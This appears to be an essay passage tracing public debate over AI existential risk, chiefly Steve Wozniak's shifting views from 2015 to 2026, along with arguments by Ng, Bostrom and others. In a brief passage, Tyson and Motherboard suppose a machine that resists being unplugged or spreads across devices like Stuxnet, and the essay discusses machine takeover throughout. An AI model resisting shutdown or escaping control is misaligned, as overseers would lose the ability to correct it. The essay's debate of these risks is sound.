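Galanos (2019) studied such "prestigious commentators" in *Exploring expanding expertise*, which draws on research into what makes someone an expert and traces how the view of AI as an existential threat took shape between 2014 and 2018. Galanos accepts that the commentators were experts in their own fields but calls their knowledge of AI "questionable". Galanos was harsher in a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, saying that Hawking and Musk had "little to no AI programming knowledge" but still influenced AI policy.

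This is a fair complaint about newspapers that treated a famous name as evidence, but it doesn't refute Hawking's argument about self-improvement, which does not depend on whether he could program. The people who were worried also included Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley who worked on AI and had written with Hawking on the subject in 2014.

### The researchers who disagreed

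Andrew Ng taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before becoming chief scientist at Baidu, the Chinese search company. Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview that Siegel shared on Robohub on February 27, presents him as someone who builds the systems that Musk and Hawking only talk about. "I don’t see any realistic path from the stuff we work on today," Ng said of the supposed danger.

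*Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a forum post from March 6, quotes Ng's best-known argument at length (UFAI is short for "unfriendly AI"). Ng said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He said that in hundreds of years, when people have colonized Mars, overcrowding and pollution might be killing them there, and someone might ask how he could fail to care. He answered that "it’s just not productive to work on that right now".

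Ng is saying here that dangerous AI is far off, not impossible, and that nothing useful can be done about it yet. The first claim depended on his estimate of hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, which already looks much too long given what AI agents can do in 2026. The second depends on how much warning people would get. A planet fills up slowly and visibly, so its inhabitants could start dealing with crowding when they noticed it. But Hawking's machine would improve itself faster and faster, which might leave little time to begin the research once it had started.

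Ng did worry about jobs. Higginbotham (2016) reports in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* that Ng repeated the Mars comparison a year later while predicting that robots would put people out of work. If Wozniak's "get rid of the slow humans" meant firing them, Ng partly agreed with him.

Bill Nye, the television science presenter, raised a more practical objection in the StarTalk studio after hearing Musk's Labrador remark. He said that somebody always has to shovel the coal, so people could simply unplug the computer. Tyson replied that the worry was about a machine that would not let them, but Nye thought that this too "seems like a solvable problem". Motherboard suggested that unplugging could be hard even if the machine did not resist, because a superintelligence might spread across connected devices, as the computer virus Stuxnet had, until the only remedy was to unplug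 "computers that we need". Wozniak had said much the same in 2011.

The press set Eric Horvitz, the head of Microsoft Research's main laboratory, against Gates. HuffPost UK's *Microsoft Research Chief Says AI Is No Threat* presented Gates as answering "Yes It Is". Horvitz had said, in a video marking his receipt of an AI research prize, that he did not expect people to lose control of AI, because "we will be very proactive in terms of how we field AI systems". His forecast assumed that people would take precautions, so it was hardly an argument against them, and he had signed the open letter that asked for more research. The BBC reported that the danger he did raise was to privacy, because AI systems could piece together facts about people from the data they leave behind.

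The press treated an article by Horvitz and Tom Dietterich, the president of the main American association of AI researchers, the same way. The forum post *(misleading title removed)* noted that the BBC and others had read the article as playing down existential risk. The post quotes a passage about a self-driving car that is told to reach the airport as quickly as possible and might run over pedestrians on the way. Horvitz and Dietterich group such stories with fears of out-of-control superintelligence, as cases in which people fail to instruct a machine correctly. This is very close to Musk's point about happiness and dopamine.

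On April 10, Horvitz, Russell and Tegmark appeared together on Science Friday, whose web page had attributed a single opinion to Musk, Gates and Wozniak. Galef (2015), in *Russell, Horvitz, and Tegmark on Science Friday*, reports that all three guests stressed how much they agreed. Horvitz called the reported disagreements overblown and said that he and Gates were close and had recently "sat together for quite a while talking about this topic".

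## How Wozniak's view changed from June 2015 to 2026

In late June 2015, three months after the interview, Wozniak spoke at the Freescale Technology Forum, a chip maker's conference in Austin, Texas. He still expected machines to be in charge one day and to keep people much as people keep dogs. But he now thought this would "turn out really good for humans", Snyder reported, and he no longer feared that computers would replace people.

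His main reason was that machines this smart would understand that "they have to keep nature", and that people are part of nature. He also thought the takeover was hundreds of years away. ITPro's *Steve Wozniak says humans will become robot pets* adds that he expected smarter machines to "realise they need us". He called people "at least the gods originally", so he may have used "gods" in the interview to mean the machines' makers rather than their rulers.

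Wozniak's calm was not as new as it looked, and his fear in the interview may have been the exception. In 2011 he had expected humans to have an easy life as pets. On May 1, 2015, between the interview and the Austin talk, he told an audience in Massachusetts that "the machines won 200 years ago" and that this made people the family pet, according to MacDailyNews. In that version, a pet is somebody who depends on machines, as most people have since the first factories.

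### Would smarter machines look after people?

"They have to keep nature" could be a practical claim. People have to keep nature because they need food, clean water and breathable air. A machine needs electricity, metals and cooling, all of which it could have on a planet without forests or bees, so it would not have to keep living things unless it had another use for them.

Wozniak may have meant instead that a sufficiently smart mind would see that nature is worth keeping. The evidence from human history is mixed. People understand ecosystems better than any other animal does, and some have used that understanding to run national parks and others to catch more fish, depending on what they wanted. Bostrom makes the general point in *Superintelligence* with his orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Some philosophers disagree because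 they think any good enough reasoner would discover moral truths, but they also need to show that a machine would act on the truths it discovered.

Even a machine that loved nature might not be good for people. Conservationists mostly protect species and habitats, not individuals. They cull deer that strip a forest bare, and people do more damage to nature than deer do.

The idea that machines will need people fits badly with the pet comparison, since most people keep a dog because they like it. Farmers needed their horses, and that protected the horses well until tractors and trucks arrived. Machines smarter than people would presumably find ways to manage without human labor.

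In March 2015, Wozniak reportedly thought AI could surpass human intellect in 30 years, but in his Austin talk that June he spoke of hundreds of years. Reports of the talk give no reason for the longer estimate, which now looks much too long, as does Andrew Ng's similar one. A long wait would leave more time for research on keeping AI safe, but it would not by itself make AI treat people any better.

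Bostrom thought people would have to build kindness into AI. Business Insider India's *Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak dismisses AI concerns* (2016) quotes Bostrom telling a London conference that developers must build AI so that it is "on our side and wants the same things as we do". Wozniak could still be right about the outcome, but in Bostrom's view that would be because engineers had solved a hard problem, not because intelligence itself leads to kindness.

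### Is it good to be a well-kept pet?

Wozniak thought people wanted to be pets. In The Fabricator's *The Woz predicts technology with more understanding*, he said that people build machines to take care of them, which suggested to him that they want to be "a well-taken-care-of dog". *Robots will make us into their pets, warns Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak* (Griffin, 2015) reports that in Austin he said he liked the Internet of Things, household objects connected to the internet, because "I don't have to think". This view has some merit, since a life without hunger or drudgery would be a great improvement for much of the world's population.

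MacDailyNews was willing to live like its two cats but added, "I wouldn't trust a visit to the vet, though." Owners decide when to put their pets down, usually with good intentions. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. A dog probably doesn't mind its position much, since it has few plans for an owner to overrule. People also spent thousands of years breeding wolves into dogs that suit them. Machines could similarly make people content by changing what people are able to want, but few people would choose that for their descendants.

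In 2023, Wozniak said he had founded Apple so that people could "do more and be more in charge of where their life goes" (Pringle, 2023, *Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak isn't scared of A.I*). That standard counts against a pet's life, because even a well-fed pet is not in charge of where its life goes.

### Headlines that still reported a warning

Griffin's headline and first sentence present Wozniak as warning about robots, but the second paragraph explains that he used to worry about AI and now thinks it will be good for people. IBTimes UK's *Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak* conveyed his tone accurately by adding "in a good way" to its headline, though it wrongly placed the conference in Austria. ITPro reported that he had changed his mind but exaggerated his earlier view, saying he had once predicted the end of the human race.

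The word "warns" was partly accurate. Wozniak joked that if the Internet of Things ever wanted to take over the world, it would first send a message asking people to build it. He also said, "If it turned on us, it would surprise us."

### From kind machines to mere tools

On July 28, 2015, a month after the Austin talk, the Future of Life Institute released its letter against autonomous weapons at a major AI conference. Wozniak signed it, and the list of notable signatories identifies him as Apple's co-founder and a member of the IEEE Computer Society. The letter called for a ban on offensive weapons that choose and attack targets beyond meaningful human control. It argued that such weapons would need no rare materials, so they would become cheap and soon reach terrorists and dictators. Someone who no longer feared that machines would rule humans could consistently sign the letter, because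 the danger it described came from the people who would use the weapons.

By October 2016 Wozniak had new reasons not to fear AI. In Austin he had accepted that machines would become smarter than people, but he now told Business Insider that Moore's law would not make them think the way people do. This corrects the weakest step in his March argument, the inference that faster chips would lead to better minds. He also said that machines could not work out for themselves what to do next. If they did become independent thinkers, he said, they would be "partners of humans".

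The second of these reasons became his favorite. Fox Business' *Steve Wozniak Does Not Share Elon Musk's Dire View of AI* quotes him telling a Las Vegas audience in October 2017 that nobody had ever talked about an AI that would sit and ask itself, "What should I do? What problem should be solved?" But a machine does not need to choose its own purpose to be dangerous. Somebody can tell it to run a company, and it will have to work out which problems to solve along the way, as the agents in the business simulations of 2026 do. The machine in Musk's example is also given its purpose, which is to make people happy.

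At Moscow State University earlier that month, Wozniak said he had thought through what truly dangerous machines would require and found "too many steps in the way". One of the biggest, he said, was that nobody knows how the brain works. In both cities he still proposed "Woz's Law", that "a human being shouldn't be allowed to harm a thinking robot", and suggested treating such a robot like a beloved pet that might one day be your master. The robot was now the pet instead of the human, but the moral was the same as when he promised to be nice to his dog.

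He was less consistent about jobs. At a conference in Seattle in 2017, he said machines probably wouldn't be able to do everything and run the world for "a couple hundred years", GeekWire reported. "I don't worry about machines being the masters of us," he said, but he did worry about lost jobs, "and we're already there." His example was clothing, which people made by hand until machines took over and the workers had to find other work. "Economics tends to always win," he said, and he called that a real fear. Yet in Las Vegas he called the idea that technology replaces jobs "a scare story". An AI company had organized that day of talks, which may have affected his tone.

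On January 24, 2018, Wozniak said at the Nordic Business Forum in Stockholm that AI did not scare him "at all", as Catherine Clifford reported for CNBC in *Steve Wozniak explains why he used to agree with Elon Musk* (2018). He argued that a two-year-old girl who sees a dog once knows forever what a dog is, while a computer has to see the image over and over. That was a fair description of most image recognition at the time. But the girl has already spent two years looking at the world, and AI models first trained on huge numbers of pictures can also learn a new category from very few examples.

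He had a better argument about infrastructure. To override people, machines would have to dig up ores, refine them and make all the products, clothes and food society uses, and he thought changing all this would take hundreds of years. This is a good reason to doubt that machines could soon exterminate people, since the machines would run out of spare parts. But it is a weak objection to the scenario in his interview, where machines run companies, because a company can pay miners to dig up ore.

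His later statements were firmer. In October 2018 he told a conference in Orlando that a takeover would require every machine to talk to every other machine and "isn't going to happen", according to TechRadar. Three years earlier he had joked that connecting everything was what the machines would ask for. Purdue University's *Apple Co-founder Wozniak Talks to Packed Crowd in Elliott Hall* (2019) reports that he did not believe robots would ever be self-conscious enough to think like humans.

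### How he explained his change of mind

In the interview, Wozniak said he had long dismissed Kurzweil's predictions until recent progress convinced him. According to Clifford's article, Wozniak was unimpressed by early AI, then sat on a panel with Kurzweil, who explained that exponential growth is hard to notice at first and then suddenly makes a great difference. (If a machine starts with a thousandth of some human ability and doubles it every year, it catches up in about ten years, and half of the gain comes in the last year.) "His formulas were right and I bought in!" Wozniak said. For two years he was "up on stages" telling people that machines were going to be conscious and think for themselves.

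The long disbelief Wozniak described in March 2015 is hard to reconcile with what he said in 2011, when he told one audience that people had created a new species and another that they would be its pets. His remarks about his dog also cast doubt on it. In March he said he was going to treat the dog well. In June, according to ITPro, he said he had got the idea "a few years ago" and had started feeding the dog filet steak and chicken every night.

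The two years on stage are hard to date. The period from spring 2011 to early 2013 fits quite well, running from the "new species" speech to his prediction at Georgia Tech that computers would work out consciousness for themselves. But it ends two years before the interview, in which he was surer than ever. If the two years ended in June 2015, they include a February 2014 talk in which he asked how anyone could make a conscious computer without understanding the brain. The 19 months from the interview to October 2016 are about the right length, but three months into them he was already saying the takeover was hundreds of years away.

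In Helsinki in 2019, Wozniak gave a different account of his change of mind. According to Nordic Business Forum's summary, he had believed computers would become conscious and "even have feelings and care about you", and began to rethink this when other industry leaders called AI the greatest threat to humanity. The best-known of those warnings came in 2014 and January 2015, and his first response, in the interview, was to agree with them. By February 2023 his account was shorter. He told CNBC that he had been convinced computers would have emotions "by a certain date", and then "I decided to change my mind", as quoted in MacDailyNews' *Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak on Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

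Wozniak went back and forth for years and probably never changed his mind all at once. Someone who gives thousands of talks is likely to simplify that story without meaning to mislead anyone.

The Helsinki version helps explain why he stopped being afraid twice, for opposite reasons. He expected a conscious machine to care about people, which is roughly what he counted on in June 2015. Once he stopped believing in conscious machines, he regarded computers as tools that people control. Neither belief covers a machine that is far more capable than people and has no feelings about them. He most needed to address that case, because superintelligence does not require consciousness.

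### The letters of 2023 and 2025

In the same February 2023 appearance, Wozniak said people "would still be in control". The next month he signed a Future of Life Institute letter asking AI companies for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Musk and more than 1,000 others also signed it, according to Taylor (2023) in *Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak says a human needs to be held responsible*.

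Wozniak told Bloomberg that people influenced him more than what he read, and that "the people I trust were going in this direction", Pringle reports. He had not suddenly become afraid again. His own worry was that criminals who already sent spam and stole passwords now had a more powerful tool, which they would use for "really evil purposes". In a BBC interview on May 8, he said a human had to take responsibility for whatever AI generates, and he wanted regulation to hold the big companies to account. But he doubted that regulators would get it right, because "the forces that drive for money usually win out".

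The pause proposed in the letter was a poor remedy for what worried Wozniak, because it would have stopped the training of stronger models without taking the existing ones away from scammers. It might have given people time to prepare, and he said he would have liked a chance to "sit back and think about A.I. a little before it's here". Gates opposed the pause, saying it "won't solve the challenges" and asking who could be made to stop. The press had grouped the two men together in 2015, but they disagreed on the first concrete proposal to slow AI down.

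Wozniak also signed the Statement on Superintelligence of October 22, 2025. The Future of Life Institute, which organized it, lists him first among the business leaders and counted almost 65,000 signatures. Engadget named him in its headline, *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban on AI*. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

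This demand goes much further than the earlier ones. The January 2015 letter called for research and the 2023 letter for a six-month pause, but the prohibition has no end date. In 2017 Wozniak said that anyone who tried to stop AI would "just get in the way of the steamroller". He does not seem to have explained why he signed. He could doubt that superintelligence is possible and still want to ban attempts to build it, in case he is wrong. He may also have followed people he trusted, as he had in 2023, so his signature is weaker evidence of his beliefs than his own words.

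### "Not a fan"

By 2025, Wozniak spoke mostly about the AI he had tried. The Stack's *Apple cofounder values trust and honesty* reports that he complained about dishonesty at a San Francisco conference that year and mentioned lawyers who had relied on case law invented by AI. He was blunter in March 2026, in interviews for Apple's fiftieth anniversary. "I am not a fan of AI," he said in Fox Business' *Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak says he's 'not a fan' of AI*. He wanted reliable content every time, and to know that a human being was thinking about what he might feel. He also disliked AI's effect on users, saying "You become dependent on it," although in 2011 he had expected the same dependence to bring an easy life.

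*Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak admits he's 'disappointed a lot' by AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Wozniak told CNN that AI's writing sounded "too dry and too perfect" and often disappointed him. He hardly used AI. Tom's Guide's *'I am not a fan of AI'* quotes him explaining that when he asked a question in which one word was the key, AI would clearly explain the general subject but miss what he was after. A few test questions are weak evidence of what the models of 2026 could do, and better models may well fix that problem, but they will not satisfy somebody who wants the words to come from a person. When CNN asked about AI replacing humans, he saw no signs of it "yet" and added that nobody can say it can't happen. This was more cautious than his 2018 statement that it "isn't going to happen."

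In Pictet's *Technology legend Steve Wozniak surveys the IT landscape*, another interview from the anniversary year, Wozniak said that the "A" in AI was correct "but it isn't intelligent". He preferred to call it "algorithmic intelligence", and he thought people mistook proper grammar for intelligence. The new name makes little difference to the danger, since he granted that such a program can beat people at chess without any emotion. He also asked how anyone could regulate something they can't define, which is awkward because he had signed a call to prohibit superintelligence. He wanted companies to disclose what they had trained their models on, and he wanted AI to cite its sources.

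Wozniak spoke at Grand Valley State University's commencement in Michigan in May 2026, where he received the first honorary doctorate in its new College of Computing, according to WGVU's *The Woz at GVSU* (2026). "You all have AI," he told the graduates, "actual intelligence!" They applauded. He then joked that he had spent his life following people who were trying to make a brain, and that engineers at one company had figured out how: "It takes nine months." PC Gamer's *Apple legend Steve Wozniak makes history again* (2026) contrasts the applause with the boos Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, received when he talked about AI transforming everything.

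The university's president, who was on the stage, took the line about actual intelligence as a serious claim about work. Mantella (2026), in *Graduates cheered Steve Wozniak's affirmation of humans over AI. Leaders, pay attention*, argues that AI replaces routine labor but is not developing talents such as judgment in new situations, which will become more valuable as AI improves. The models did do badly on judgment in Epoch AI's tests that autumn. But those tests measured what AI could do in 2026, and most of the graduates will be working for another forty years.
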